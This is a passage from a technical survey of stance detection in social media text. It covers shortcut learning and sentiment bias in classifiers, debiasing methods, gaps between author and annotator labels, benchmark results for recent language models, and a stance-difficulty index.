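The organizers left "neither" out of the average because most tweets reveal no stance toward a given target. They compared such tweets to the irrelevant documents in a web search. As they pointed out, a system still loses points for wrongly calling such a tweet "favor" or "against", but the penalty is mild. The guesser mislabels all 230 "neither" tweets in the test set and still scores 65.2. A macro-F1 over all three labels would lower its score to 43.5.

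### Models that never see the target

The text-only baseline tests the opposite kind of ignorance, that of a classifier that reads the text but doesn't know the target. Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, applied it to six collections of English tweets. They used BERT, an early language model that researchers adapt to a task by training it on labeled examples, in a version that had already learned from tweets. They trained it once on the tweets alone and once on the tweets together with their targets. The macro-F1 scores were as follows:

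| Dataset | Subject | Text only | Text and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| WT–WT | company mergers | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| SemEval-2016 | five controversial targets | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| Multi-Target | pairs of politicians | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| RumourEval 2017 | rumors | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| RumourEval 2019 | rumors | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| Encryption | the debate over encryption | 0.778 | 0.755 |

The text-only model matched or beat the model that was also given the target on three datasets and came close on the rest. On WT–WT, where the task is to decide whether a tweet supports or refutes the claim that a merger will happen, the text-only model nearly reached the human score of 0.736. The target helped more when Kaushal and colleagues trained the models on healthcare mergers and tested them on an entertainment merger. In that test, the text-only model scored 0.347 and the model with the target scored 0.433.

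A model that ignores the target rarely loses accuracy on these datasets, because few of their tweets are paired with two targets that need different labels. Such tweets make up 2 percent of WT–WT, and SemEval-2016 has none. One in WT–WT reports that a merger of Aetna and Humana is still probable but a merger of Anthem and Cigna is unlikely. Certain words also signal the label. For example, "block" appears in 22 percent of the WT–WT tweets that refute a merger. A model can also use sentiment to predict the label, although the correlation is in an unexpected direction. On a scale from 0 for negative to 1 for positive, supporting tweets averaged 0.24 and refuting ones 0.66.

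A model that scores high on the text alone may be relying on tone, but it can sometimes infer the target and reason about it properly. For example, the target of a tweet about unborn babies is probably abortion. A model that is given the target may also use it, even if the text alone is enough for a high score. When text-only scores are high, results on the dataset don't show which of these a model is doing.

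To test whether models use the target, Kaushal and colleagues added new targets to the WT–WT tweets. They paired tweets with mergers that the tweets did not discuss and labeled these pairs "unrelated". They also added negated targets, so that a tweet supporting a merger counts as refuting the claim that the merger won't happen. On the resulting 111,596 pairs, the text-only model's score fell from 0.72 to 0.26, close to the 0.22 from random guessing. The score of the model that was also given the target fell only to 0.51. That model had evidently learned to use the target to some extent, which could not be seen from the original test.

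### Replies that need their target

Some texts reveal their author's stance even to a reader who doesn't know the target. A person who replies "Fake news" to a rumor is denying it, whatever the rumor is. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, estimated how common such replies are in the Twitter part of RumourEval 2019, whose labels are support, deny, query and comment. Two annotators read replies without the tweet that started each conversation, guessed the stance, and said whether they needed that tweet to infer it. If they guessed wrong, the researchers counted the reply as needing its target.

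In the test set, 72 percent of denials could stand alone, compared with 30 percent of queries, 13 percent of expressions of support and none of the sampled comments. Annotators agreed only moderately on which replies could stand alone (kappa = 0.565), so the category is not sharply defined. But a text-only model that recognizes "This is false" as a denial is interpreting the reply correctly, so part of its success on this dataset is legitimate.

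Li and Scarton then scored models separately on replies that needed the target and replies that did not. They used a weighted F2, a variant of F1 that emphasizes recall more, and gave the most weight to support and denial.

| Model | Target needed | Target not needed |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, reply only | 0.346 | 0.749 |
| BERTweet, reply and original tweet | 0.329 | 0.635 |
| LLaMA-based chatbot, reply only | 0.227 | 0.319 |
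| LLaMA-based chatbot, reply and original tweet | 0.318 | 0.685 |

BERTweet, the kind of BERT that Kaushal and colleagues had used, did no better overall with the original tweet, even where people needed it. Three more complex systems given the whole conversation found no target-dependent support or denial that the reply-only BERTweet had missed. The chatbot, which had no training on the task, did better with the original tweet.

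In a further test, Li and Scarton replaced the target, the original tweet, with a blank or with a tweet about another rumor, and counted how many of BERTweet's answers stayed the same. Among replies that needed the target, 70 percent of its "deny" answers stayed the same with the blank and 83 percent with the other rumor. For "support", the figures were 40 and 54 percent. A reply about one rumor should usually count as a mere comment when paired with another, so most of these answers should have changed. The model had apparently learned to judge denials mainly from negative words such as "not".

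The researchers partly fixed this by giving extra weight in training to examples that a text-only model got wrong, and by comparing each reply more directly with the original tweet. Combined with a text-only model, the new system scored 0.396 on replies that needed the target, which was an improvement but still only about half its score on the other replies.

### Measuring bias across sentiment groups

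SemEval-2016, P-Stance and VAST are all still used as benchmarks, and SemEval-2016 has outlasted the software it was built to test. P-Stance holds 21,574 tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, while the texts in VAST cover a wide range of topics. A 2024 study by Li and colleagues used all three datasets to examine GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-70b-chat. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

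Li and colleagues divided the texts into positive, neutral and negative groups and calculated the recall for each stance label within each group. If a model relies on tone, it will find most of the "favor" texts in the positive group but miss many of the "against" ones. The standard deviation of the recalls measures this unevenness:

RStd = √[ (1/K) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² ]

Here *K* is the number of stance labels, *Rᵢ* the recall for label *i* and *R̄* the mean of the recalls. Bias-SSC, short for sentiment-stance spurious correlation, is the average over the three groups:

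Bias-SSC = [ RStd(positive) + RStd(neutral) + RStd(negative) ] / 3

For example, suppose a model's recall on positive texts is 90 percent for "favor", 60 percent for "neutral" and 30 percent for "against". The mean is 60 and RStd is √[(30² + 0² + 30²) / 3], or 24.5. If all three recalls were 60 percent, RStd would be zero.

Because the measure uses recall, it depends little on how common each label is. Li and colleagues checked this by drawing equal numbers of "favor", "against" and "neither" texts from each sentiment group, and the result for GPT-3.5 changed only from 27.1 to 27.3.

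However, the score cannot identify the cause of the unevenness. With three labels, a model that always answers "against" has recalls of 100, 0 and 0 percent in every group, and a Bias-SSC of 47.1. A model that follows sentiment perfectly also has one recall of 100 and two of 0 in every group, so it gets the same score. Distinguishing them requires checking which label each model leans toward in each group. Li and colleagues plotted this and found that the language models leaned toward "favor" on positive texts and toward "against" on negative ones.

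They tried three kinds of instruction: a plain description of the task, the same description with four worked examples, and a warning that a sentence's sentiment need not match its author's attitude. The table shows Bias-SSC scores, where lower is better.

| Model and dataset | Plain description | Worked examples | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, SemEval-2016 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 19.2 |
| LLaMA-2, P-Stance | 23.4 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
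| GPT-3.5, SemEval-2016 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5, P-Stance | 23.7 | 22.8 | 23.5 |

The warning made LLaMA-2 slightly worse on both datasets and helped GPT-3.5 noticeably on only one. Worked examples helped GPT-3.5 on SemEval-2016 but hurt LLaMA-2 by about as much.

The averages also conceal large differences between the groups. On positive P-Stance tweets, GPT-3.5 with the plain description had an RStd of 33.8, compared with 13.9 on negative ones. P-Stance has only two labels, and with two labels RStd is half the difference between the recalls. GPT-3.5's recall on positive tweets therefore differed by about 68 percentage points between "favor" and "against". The same model's F1 on P-Stance as a whole was a respectable 81.6. (GPT-4 supplied the sentiment labels for this dataset, so some of the grouping may be wrong.)

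Across 97 sets of results, higher Bias-SSC tended to go with lower F1 (correlation −0.40). Some correlation is expected, since missing most examples of one label also lowers F1. But the correlation is moderate, and a model can evidently get a good F1 while leaning strongly toward tone.

### Trying to train the shortcut away

More training data does not necessarily remove a shortcut. In *Stance Detection Benchmark*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) trained a model on ten stance datasets together. Its average score was 4 points higher than that of models trained on one dataset each, but it was less robust to paraphrases, spelling errors and the added empty phrase "and false is not true". Schiller and colleagues suspected that it had learned the biases of all ten datasets.

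Counterfactual methods attack the shortcut directly, by considering what would happen if part of the input were different. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, did this inside the model. Their system scores each label once from the text and target together and once as if only the text had an effect. It then subtracts the second score from the first:

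corrected score = score(text and target) − score(text alone)

Suppose a text full of angry words scores 2.2 for "against" and 1.6 for "favor" when the model uses both the text and the target, but 2.0 and 0.5 when it uses the text alone. Subtracting the text-only scores leaves 0.2 for "against" and 1.1 for "favor", so the answer changes to "favor". Subtraction can also discard useful evidence in the text. To limit this, Yuan and colleagues trained the text-only part to avoid information that helps decide whether the text mentions the target or takes any stance toward it.

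The system was trained on SemEval-2016 and tested on the original tweets and several harder test sets. Each score is the mean of the F1 scores for "favor" and "against".

| Test set | BERT, text only | BERT, text and target | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 67.8 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Opinion about something other than the target | 38.2 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Donald Trump, a target absent from training | 11.4 | 28.1 | 40.8 |
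| Target replaced by another | 32.0 | 47.1 | 56.9 |
| Target negated | 17.6 | 17.4 | 18.0 |

The method gained only 2 points on the original tweets but 10 to 13 on replaced and unseen targets, where the shortcut lowered scores the most. It had almost no effect on negated targets. A score of 18 is below the roughly 30 that random guessing would earn, as one would expect if the models mostly kept their old answer when the target changed to its opposite. None of the ten systems compared scored above 26 on that set.

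Li and colleagues changed the training examples instead, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts in two ways. The first changed the words and emotions and rephrased the target but kept the stance, so the label stayed the same. The second made the smallest change that would reverse the stance, so the label changed too. They then trained a small separate network to correct the large model's answer where necessary, based on the text, the answer and the model's stated reasons.

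On SemEval-2016, this lowered Bias-SSC from 27.5 to 9.6 for LLaMA-2 and from 18.1 to 11.3 for GPT-3.5. LLaMA-2's average stance score rose from 68.0 to 73.8, and GPT-3.5's rose from 73.3 to 76.2. On P-Stance, Bias-SSC remained at 16 or more for both models. On SemEval targets the network had not been trained on, GPT-3.5's stance score rose only from 71.5 to 72.5.

The rewritten examples were essential. With a correction network trained on the original tweets alone, GPT-3.5 scored 70.4 on SemEval-2016, lower than with no correction. On VAST, Li and colleagues left out only the rewordings that preserved the stance. Bias-SSC doubled from 13.3 to 26.5, but F1 fell only from 80.0 to 79.4, so F1 alone would have suggested that those examples made no difference.

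Three researchers checked 500 rewritten samples and judged that 91 percent of the rewordings and 89 percent of the reversals followed the instructions. The network may have learned some wrong labels from the rest.

### Checks for a sound test

Assuming that the gold labels are correct, the following checks would expose most of these failures:

- **Baselines with half the input.** The tester trains one classifier without the target and another without the text. If either comes close to the full model, the dataset cannot establish that the full model relates the text to the target.
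- **Swapped targets and reworded texts.** The tester includes both. Some of the new targets should reverse the stance, because a model can handle unrelated ones simply by noticing that the text doesn't mention them.
- **Results split by sentiment.** The tester reports separate scores for texts in which sentiment and stance agree and texts in which they conflict, with the size of each group. SemEval-2016 already has the labels for this, and about 1,100 of its tweets are in conflict.
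- **Scores for every label and target.** These appear next to the pooled score and include "neutral" or "neither".

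## Who decides what the speaker's stance was

The gold labels in most stance datasets record what annotators thought a speaker meant. Annotators usually don't know the speaker and can't ask them, so a model can match the gold label and still be wrong about the speaker's stance.

For example, one Twitter user thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at book signings in Edinburgh and added "You did not disappoint!" The tweet reads as praise, but the user later explained that the writer had publicly embarrassed them over whether they were really flying to Singapore after the event. If annotators had labeled this tweet "favor", a model that detected the user's anger would be marked wrong for disagreeing with them.

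### Asking the authors

We have the user's explanation because Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked people to label their own tweets for *iSarcasm*. *iSarcasm* distinguishes intended sarcasm, where the writer means to be sarcastic, from perceived sarcasm, where the audience takes the text as sarcastic. It uses "sarcasm" broadly, to include other irony, satire, exaggeration and understatement.

Earlier datasets relied on tags such as #sarcasm or on annotators' judgments, and the two often conflict. In one older collection, annotators judged 486 of 831 tagged tweets to be non-sarcastic without seeing the tags. Tags also record intention imperfectly, because some people use them in earnest tweets about sarcasm, and others may add one only when the text alone would mislead.

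Each of Oprea and Magdy's participants submitted one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, explained why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and rephrased it sincerely. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one for the survey. A linguist rejected sarcastic tweets with unclear or unjustified explanations. This and other checks reduced the sarcastic tweets from 1,236 to 777, so outsiders still had some influence on the labels. The dataset also has 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets.

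Three readers then labeled each tweet in a test set, and the majority decided the perceived label:

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30 percent of the intended sarcasm, and 45 percent of the tweets they took as sarcastic were not meant that way. Pairs of readers agreed only modestly, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.39. By the counts in the table, the majority label agreed somewhat better with the people who wrote the tweets, at about 0.51. Voting evidently removes some individual mistakes, but it can't correct mistakes that most readers make.

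The readers' F1 for sarcasm, measured against the authors' labels, was 0.616. F1 stays the same if the two sets of labels are swapped, so with the readers' labels as the gold labels, a model that correctly labeled every author's intention would also score 0.616, while a model that reproduced the readers' labels would score 1.

Oprea and Magdy also tested seven sarcasm detectors, small neural networks that predate today's large language models. The best scored 0.364, barely above the score of about 0.32 for calling every tweet sarcastic. The same detector had scored 0.874 on tweets labeled by hashtag. Such a gap can arise when sarcasm is more common in one dataset than in another, but another detector scored 0.788 on Reddit comments and only 0.286 on iSarcasm, which has a similar proportion of sarcasm. The Reddit collection is far larger, which may have helped. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha,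 Oprea and colleagues, 2022) later extended author labeling to Arabic for a competition that drew 60 teams.

### How the label depends on the reader

In *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020), Oprea and Magdy compared how readers from different backgrounds judged sarcasm in tweets. On tweets by British women aged 25 to 34, readers from the same group scored an F1 of 0.640 against the writers' own labels, while American men over 45 scored 0.526. Both groups found about 63 percent of the sarcastic tweets, but the older men more often saw sarcasm where the writer had meant none. For tweets by young American men, the corresponding difference in F1 was not statistically significant.

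In a second round, readers could also look at the author's profile and other tweets. Most of the differences between groups disappeared, but accuracy hardly improved. Young British women now found 72 percent of the sarcasm in tweets by their peers, but they also mistook more non-sarcastic tweets for sarcasm, and their F1 stayed at 0.640. With only 30 sarcastic tweets from each group of authors, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

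Readers who notice the same cues can still give different labels. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of sarcasm in Yoruba, three annotators marked 31, 41 and 46 percent of the same texts as sarcastic. The researchers questioned them afterward and found that all three had recognized the same cues but had required different amounts of evidence. The same could happen with Nora's "What great weather" on a gray day, where the calculation gave a 44 percent probability that she was displeased. An annotator who needs 40 percent confidence would label the remark ironic and one who needs 50 percent would not, even though both accept that probability.

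Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong about the author. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Other people and five language models from 2023 and 2024 then labeled the same posts. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, yet their majority labels had a macro-F1 of 0.40 against the authors' labels. Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Low scores are unsurprising with 28 labels to choose from, and recognizing emotion is a different task from detecting stance.

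### Disagreement within a community

Dataset makers sometimes recruit annotators from the community that a text concerns, assuming they will understand it better. Reclaimed slurs are a hard test of this approach. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (April 2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues selected 300 posts from Twitter and existing hate speech datasets, 100 for each of three slurs: the f-word (against gay people), the b-word and the n-word.

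Each of the 21 annotators belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur they worked on. They saw only the text and answered seven questions about it. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for several annotators and missing answers. Zero means no more agreement than random answers would produce, and Chance and colleagues treat 0.80 as high.

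| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author belongs to the group, is this a reclaimed use, and of what kind? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory, assuming nothing about the author? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What is the main context, such as quotation or sarcasm? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Is there a secondary context? (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
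| Should a moderation system report the post if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should it report the post if the author does not? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Agreement was highest, though still poor, on whether the use was derogatory, which was the question closest to stance. The lowest figures warrant some caution because alpha, like kappa, can fall below zero even when nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every post.

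Some of the disagreement was about what the posts meant. One reader took a post about women wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Some posts used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word for cigarettes. Annotators also had trouble telling whether a reclaimed slur expressed pride or camaraderie, and sometimes couldn't imagine that its use in a post was reclaimed.

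Annotators also differed over who may use a word and how much harm it does. In interviews with seven annotators, one trans person said that it was mainly cisgender gay men who had reclaimed the f-word, so it belonged to another group. Those who discussed the b-word said that speakers in some countries outside the United States use it more explicitly to attack women. Knowing exactly what an author meant would not settle such differences, because an annotator can believe that the author felt no contempt and still want the post taken down.

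Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text for attacks on identity groups. For each n-word post, they measured the gap between the tool's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. The average gap was 0.14 when annotators imagined an author outside the community and 0.42 when they imagined one inside it. The tool gives each text a single score, so it cannot match the annotators' answers under both assumptions about the author.

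The researchers conclude that shared identity is not enough to produce a reliable gold standard. Their results support this for posts without context, but the sample was small and came from networks for AI researchers. The annotators also received no training, so clearer shared instructions might have raised agreement on some questions.

### The stance of a text and the stance of a person

Bhattacharya and colleagues have a more basic objection to labeling single messages. They argue that stance fundamentally belongs to a person rather than to a message, and that researchers concentrate on messages mainly because rich information about users is hard to get. The same message may express support when it comes from one group and opposition when it comes from another. People also change their minds, especially after major events. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore call for datasets that record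 users' values and backgrounds and measure their stance toward the same target at regular intervals.

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared the stances labeled in 1,372 tweets with what the 1,129 Americans who wrote them had said in surveys about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks or COVID-19 vaccines. With neutral survey answers left out, more than 90 percent of people whose tweets looked pro-Trump or anti-vaccine had said the same in the survey. But about 30 percent of those whose tweets looked pro-vaccine or pro-mask had said the opposite.

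Annotators may have read the mismatched tweets correctly. Many of the vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated, and some of the people who posted them had apparently been reluctant when they took the survey months earlier. But changes of mind can't explain all the mismatches, because the same person's answers to two surveys matched more often than a tweet and a survey did, even over similar intervals. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people may also express different views on Twitter than in a survey. The 30 percent figure is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary sample, because the researchers chose similar numbers of supporters and opponents, even though opponents of vaccines and masks were a minority in the survey.

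Labels for texts are still useful to anyone who wants to know what a post conveys to its audience. Burnham defines a text's stance as what a human reader with a given context would infer from it. By this definition, "I got my vaccine today and I'm so glad!" is in favor of vaccination even if its author opposed vaccines last spring.

Burnham's definition is sound if the dataset also specifies the reader and the context, since the sarcasm studies show that both can change the answer. The definition is also compatible with the approach Bhattacharya and colleagues propose. A researcher who wants to know whether people will accept a vaccine needs the person's stance, and one tweet is weak evidence of that. An overseer who asks whether someone means harm is also asking about the person, but usually has only texts as evidence.

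### What agreement shows, and when to answer "cannot tell"

When annotators agree on a text and a model gives a different answer, the model is probably wrong about how people like the annotators would understand the text. Showing that it is wrong about the speaker's stance requires further evidence, such as the speaker's explanation or later messages. The distinction matters most for texts like the book-signing tweet, where reasonable readers could all make the same mistake.

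When annotators disagree, a mismatch between a model's answer and the majority label is weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose three of five annotators choose "against" and two choose "neutral". A model that answers "neutral" is wrong by majority vote but agrees with two competent readers. Counting that answer as equal to one that contradicts five unanimous annotators exaggerates the model's failure. Comparing the model's probabilities with the annotators' 60–40 split would be fairer, although the split measures how much readers differ, not the probability that the speaker was against the target.

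Researchers should also find out why annotators disagree. If some didn't know about Trump's quarrel with Univision, researchers should tell them. If they disagree about whether a community's own use of a slur is acceptable, there may be no single correct answer. The label "cannot tell" is appropriate when the speaker had a stance but the available text and context leave more than one reading reasonably likely.

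How likely a reading must be depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong label costs *w* and "cannot tell" costs *a*, it is worth giving a label only when the probability *p* that it is right satisfies

(1 − p) · w < a, or p > 1 − a/w

If a mistake is five times as bad as withholding judgment, *p* must exceed 0.8. For Nora's remark, the probability of displeasure was 0.91 in the storm and 0.02 in sunshine, so both cases justify a label. On the gray day, the probability that she was pleased was only 0.56, so the right answer is "cannot tell".

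Current models tend to overuse the "neutral" label, so a test should score "neutral" separately from "cannot tell". One widely shared tweet in Joseph and colleagues' sample said that staying home with children is more stressful than going to work. A parent who shared it could have supported lockdowns while finding them exhausting. The annotators had to guess in such cases and record how confident they were. On lockdown tweets where neither annotator was very confident, 61 percent of the total, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.40. Datasets that discard texts with low agreement, as SemEval-2016 did, lose many of the examples that could test whether a model withholds judgment when it should.

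## How current models do on stance detection

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares five systems on two datasets. VAST pairs single English texts with targets. ZS-CSD, by Ding and colleagues, consists of Chinese conversations from the social network Weibo, and the task is to label the stance of the last message. Four systems are general language models. The fifth, Jev, is a "decision model" that TypeSafe AI built to pick one of several given options instead of writing text. All five received definitions of the three labels, but no worked examples and no training on either dataset.

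The table shows macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by two kinds of error on ZS-CSD. A reversal is a "favor" text labeled "against", or the other way round.

| System | VAST | ZS-CSD | Reversals | Errors involving "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 35 | 620 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 101 | 609 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | 373 | 702 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | 275 | 803 |
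| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | 462 | 711 |

On VAST, all five systems score within 5 points of one another, and the difference between GPT-5.6 and Jev is not statistically significant. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, scored 79.9, higher than all five, after training on VAST examples. It may have learned how VAST's annotators tended to label, along with any shortcuts in the data.

The systems' scores differ much more on the conversations. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 score above 72, the other three score below 59, and even the specially trained Qwen2.5-7B reaches only 60.9. Scores have risen quickly since Ding and colleagues published the dataset in 2025, when their best system scored 43.8 and GPT-4o mini scored 38.2.

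### Support mistaken for opposition

GPT-5.6 mislabeled 655 of the 2,584 conversations and Jev mislabeled 1,075. Of Jev's 420 additional errors, 338 are reversals.

Reversals show better than macro-F1 whether a system can read stance. Many errors involving "neutral" are only about where to draw the line around a loosely defined label. In a reversal, the system detects an attitude but gets its direction wrong. An overseer that makes this mistake confuses a group's defenders with its enemies. A system could avoid reversals by answering "neutral" whenever it was unsure, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 also made fewer errors involving "neutral" than Jev did.

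One conversation in ZS-CSD shows how a model can reverse a speaker's stance. The target is the claim that parents should check their children's homework. One user writes "How shameless!" and complains that teachers are passing their own work on to parents. Another replies "How shameless!" and complains about people who have children and expect teachers to raise them. The second user supports the claim, but a small model trained by Ding and colleagues answered "against", an error they attribute to its reliance on emotional cues.

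Besides tone, other possible causes are losing track of who is answering whom and misunderstanding the target. All five systems did worse on targets that are full claims, like the one about homework, than on targets that are noun phrases. GPT-5.6 scored 70.7 on claims and 78.0 on noun phrases, and Jev scored 55.3 and 63.5. Jev was already 23 points behind GPT-5.6 in two-message conversations, so long conversations don't explain its weakness. With six or more messages the gap was 14 points, mainly because GPT-5.6 did worse.

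Earlier messages in a conversation do not always help a model detect stance. Xiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All or None*, gave four small Qwen models either the last message of each ZS-CSD conversation or the whole conversation. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 44.0 both times. With the whole conversation, two others scored 2 to 3 points higher and the smallest scored 5 points lower. One difficulty is that many messages are off topic; GPT-4o mini classified 57 percent as irrelevant to the target. Xiang and colleagues then added earlier messages one at a time, keeping each only if it increased the model's confidence in its answer. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's score to 46.6.

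The October comparison has no scores for GPT-5.6 on the last message alone, so it is unclear how much of the model's lead comes from following the replies.

### Conditions of the comparison

Li and colleagues switched off reasoning in the four language models, which probably lowered their scores on conversations. When Xiang and colleagues told models to reason step by step, all four small models improved on ZS-CSD, by between 1.5 and 13 points. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets* (2025) reports that accuracy on company filings and earnings calls rose by about 4 percentage points when the examples in the prompt included worked reasoning. Stronger models may gain less.

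The systems also worked under different conditions. GPT-5.6 received up to 100 conversations per request and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25, with instructions to judge each independently, while the others received one at a time. Batches might help a model by showing it several texts about the same target, or might distract it. Labeling the whole ZS-CSD test set cost 8 cents with Jev and $3.92 with GPT-5.6, a difference that matters to anyone screening many messages.

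### The trouble with "neutral"

On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 beat Jev by more than 22 points of F1 on both "favor" and "against", but the two were almost equal on "neutral", at 58.7 and 59.0. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 21 ranked systems labeled Arabic tweets about women driving, a target absent from the training data. The winner, which combined the votes of six language models, was also weak on tweets with no stance. It scored 0.90 on the official measure, which averages F1 over "favor" and "against" and leaves out "none", as in SemEval-2016. Including "none" lowers its average to 0.66, which implies an F1 of only about 0.20 on that label.

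The official measure gave teams little reason to handle "none" well, and many systems assigned a stance to news headlines and factual reports. The winning team also used published leaderboard scores to work out what kinds of errors it was making, then adjusted its answers. Its score of 0.90 therefore partly reflects information about the test set.

The best score on two other new targets, electric cars and a three-term school year, was higher still, at 0.94. Albalawi and colleagues suggest that tone and stance match more often in those debates. Opponents of the school reform were mostly blunt, whereas people arguing about women driving used more sarcasm and conditional support. The organizers did not test this explanation, and the targets also differ in how common each label is. They found that smaller models often misclassified mock congratulations as support.

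Other systems also predict a stance too often, particularly opposition. *MMDS-Bench* (2026) tests 12 models on social media replies and reports a tendency to choose "disagree" when the evidence is ambiguous, indirect or insufficient.

### Measuring how hard a text is

An average score hides the difference between texts that state a stance outright and texts that leave it to the reader. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, proposed a measure of this difference in June 2026, the Stance Inference Complexity Index. It rates a text and its target on seven dimensions, each from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard). Here are illustrative ratings for "The policy is harsh but necessary", the example from Song and colleagues, with the policy as the target:

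| Dimension | What makes a text harder | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target visibility | It doesn't name the target | 0 |
| Scope alignment | It is mainly about something else | 0 |
| Pragmatic implicitness | It expresses the stance indirectly | 1 |
| Knowledge requirement | The reader needs background knowledge | 0 |
| Context dependence | The reader needs the surrounding conversation | 1 |
| Label ambiguity | Another label would be defensible | 1 |
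| Polarity–stance gap | The tone conflicts with the stance | 3 |

The index combines the average rating with the highest one:

SICI = 0.65 · (mean / 4) + 0.35 · (maximum / 4)

The ratings add up to 6, so the mean is 6/7, or 0.86, and the maximum is 3. The index is 0.65 × 0.214 + 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.40. Niu and Zhang included the maximum because one severe difficulty can mislead a reader. In this example, the maximum supplies about two-thirds of the total. It also makes the index sensitive to a single judgment. The index falls to 0.29 if the polarity–stance gap is rated 2 and rises to 0.51 if the gap is rated 4.

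Niu and Zhang had GPT-4o mini rate the texts, then tested how well several models labeled them. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results, in percent, on tweets from SemEval-2016. The last two columns show how often the model gave each answer, right or wrong.

| SICI | Accuracy | Answered "against" | Answered "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 85.8 | 61.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 71.5 | 61.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 42.3 | not given | not given |
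| 0.5–0.6 | 57.2 | 70.0 | 16.8 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 29.4 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 38.3 | 43.4 | 54.5 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 37.5 | 23.4 | 75.0 |

The model's typical error on easier texts was to label them "against" when they weren't, while on the hardest ones it tended to miss real opposition. It answered "none" for 68 of the 87 "against" tweets with an index of at least 0.70. Accuracy recovers somewhat after the 0.4–0.5 band, but Niu and Zhang warn that this can happen simply because more of the correct labels are "none".

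"None" can also be the right answer for a hard text. In VAST, 250 of the 288 texts with an index of at least 0.70 have that label because they reveal too little about the author's stance. When Niu and Zhang counted only the texts in both datasets that had a definite stance, accuracy was 76 percent for texts with an index below 0.45, 61 percent for those between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32 percent for those above 0.70.

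GPT-4o, a stronger model, did much better than GPT-4o mini in the middle of the range, with 70 percent accuracy in the 0.4–0.5 band. But it answered "none" even more often in the 0.7–0.8 band, 84 percent of the time. Both models date from 2024, and Niu and Zhang tested no models from GPT-5.6's generation.

### What the index leaves uncertain

Niu and Zhang report a correlation of −0.95 between their index and accuracy when both are averaged over groups of texts. For individual texts, the correlation is only −0.24, so the index explains about 6 percent of the variation in whether the model was right. When the texts are grouped, whether they name the target correlates with accuracy almost as strongly by itself, at 0.92.

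The polarity–stance gap is the dimension closest to the question of whether models confuse stance with tone, but removing it from the index slightly improved the correlation with accuracy. Conflicts between tone and stance may rarely have caused these models to make errors. Or GPT-4o mini may not reliably recognize such conflicts, in which case its ratings would miss the texts that mislead it. Researchers could check this by measuring the gap directly with the human sentiment labels in SemEval-2016.

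Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, also rated 200 of the texts, and the three agreed fairly well (alpha = 0.77). But models can make the same mistakes, and no people rated the texts. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The bands in its main table add up to more than the stated total of 1,249 tweets, and accuracy on the hardest tweets is about 38 percent in that table but 58 percent in the test of remedies.

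### Fifteen attempts at a remedy

Niu and Zhang tried 15 methods on 187 tweets whose index was at least 0.70. One was the plain prompt that served as the baseline, and they excluded another because a formatting failure made its answers unreadable. None of the remaining 13 remedies with published scores beat the plain prompt.

| Method | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.3 |
| Asking several times and taking a vote | 58.3 |
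| Adding Wikipedia passages | 57.8 |
| Breaking the target into parts | 55.1 |
| Choosing instructions to suit the type of difficulty | 52.9 |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 50.8 |
| Adding worked examples of similar difficulty | 49.2 |
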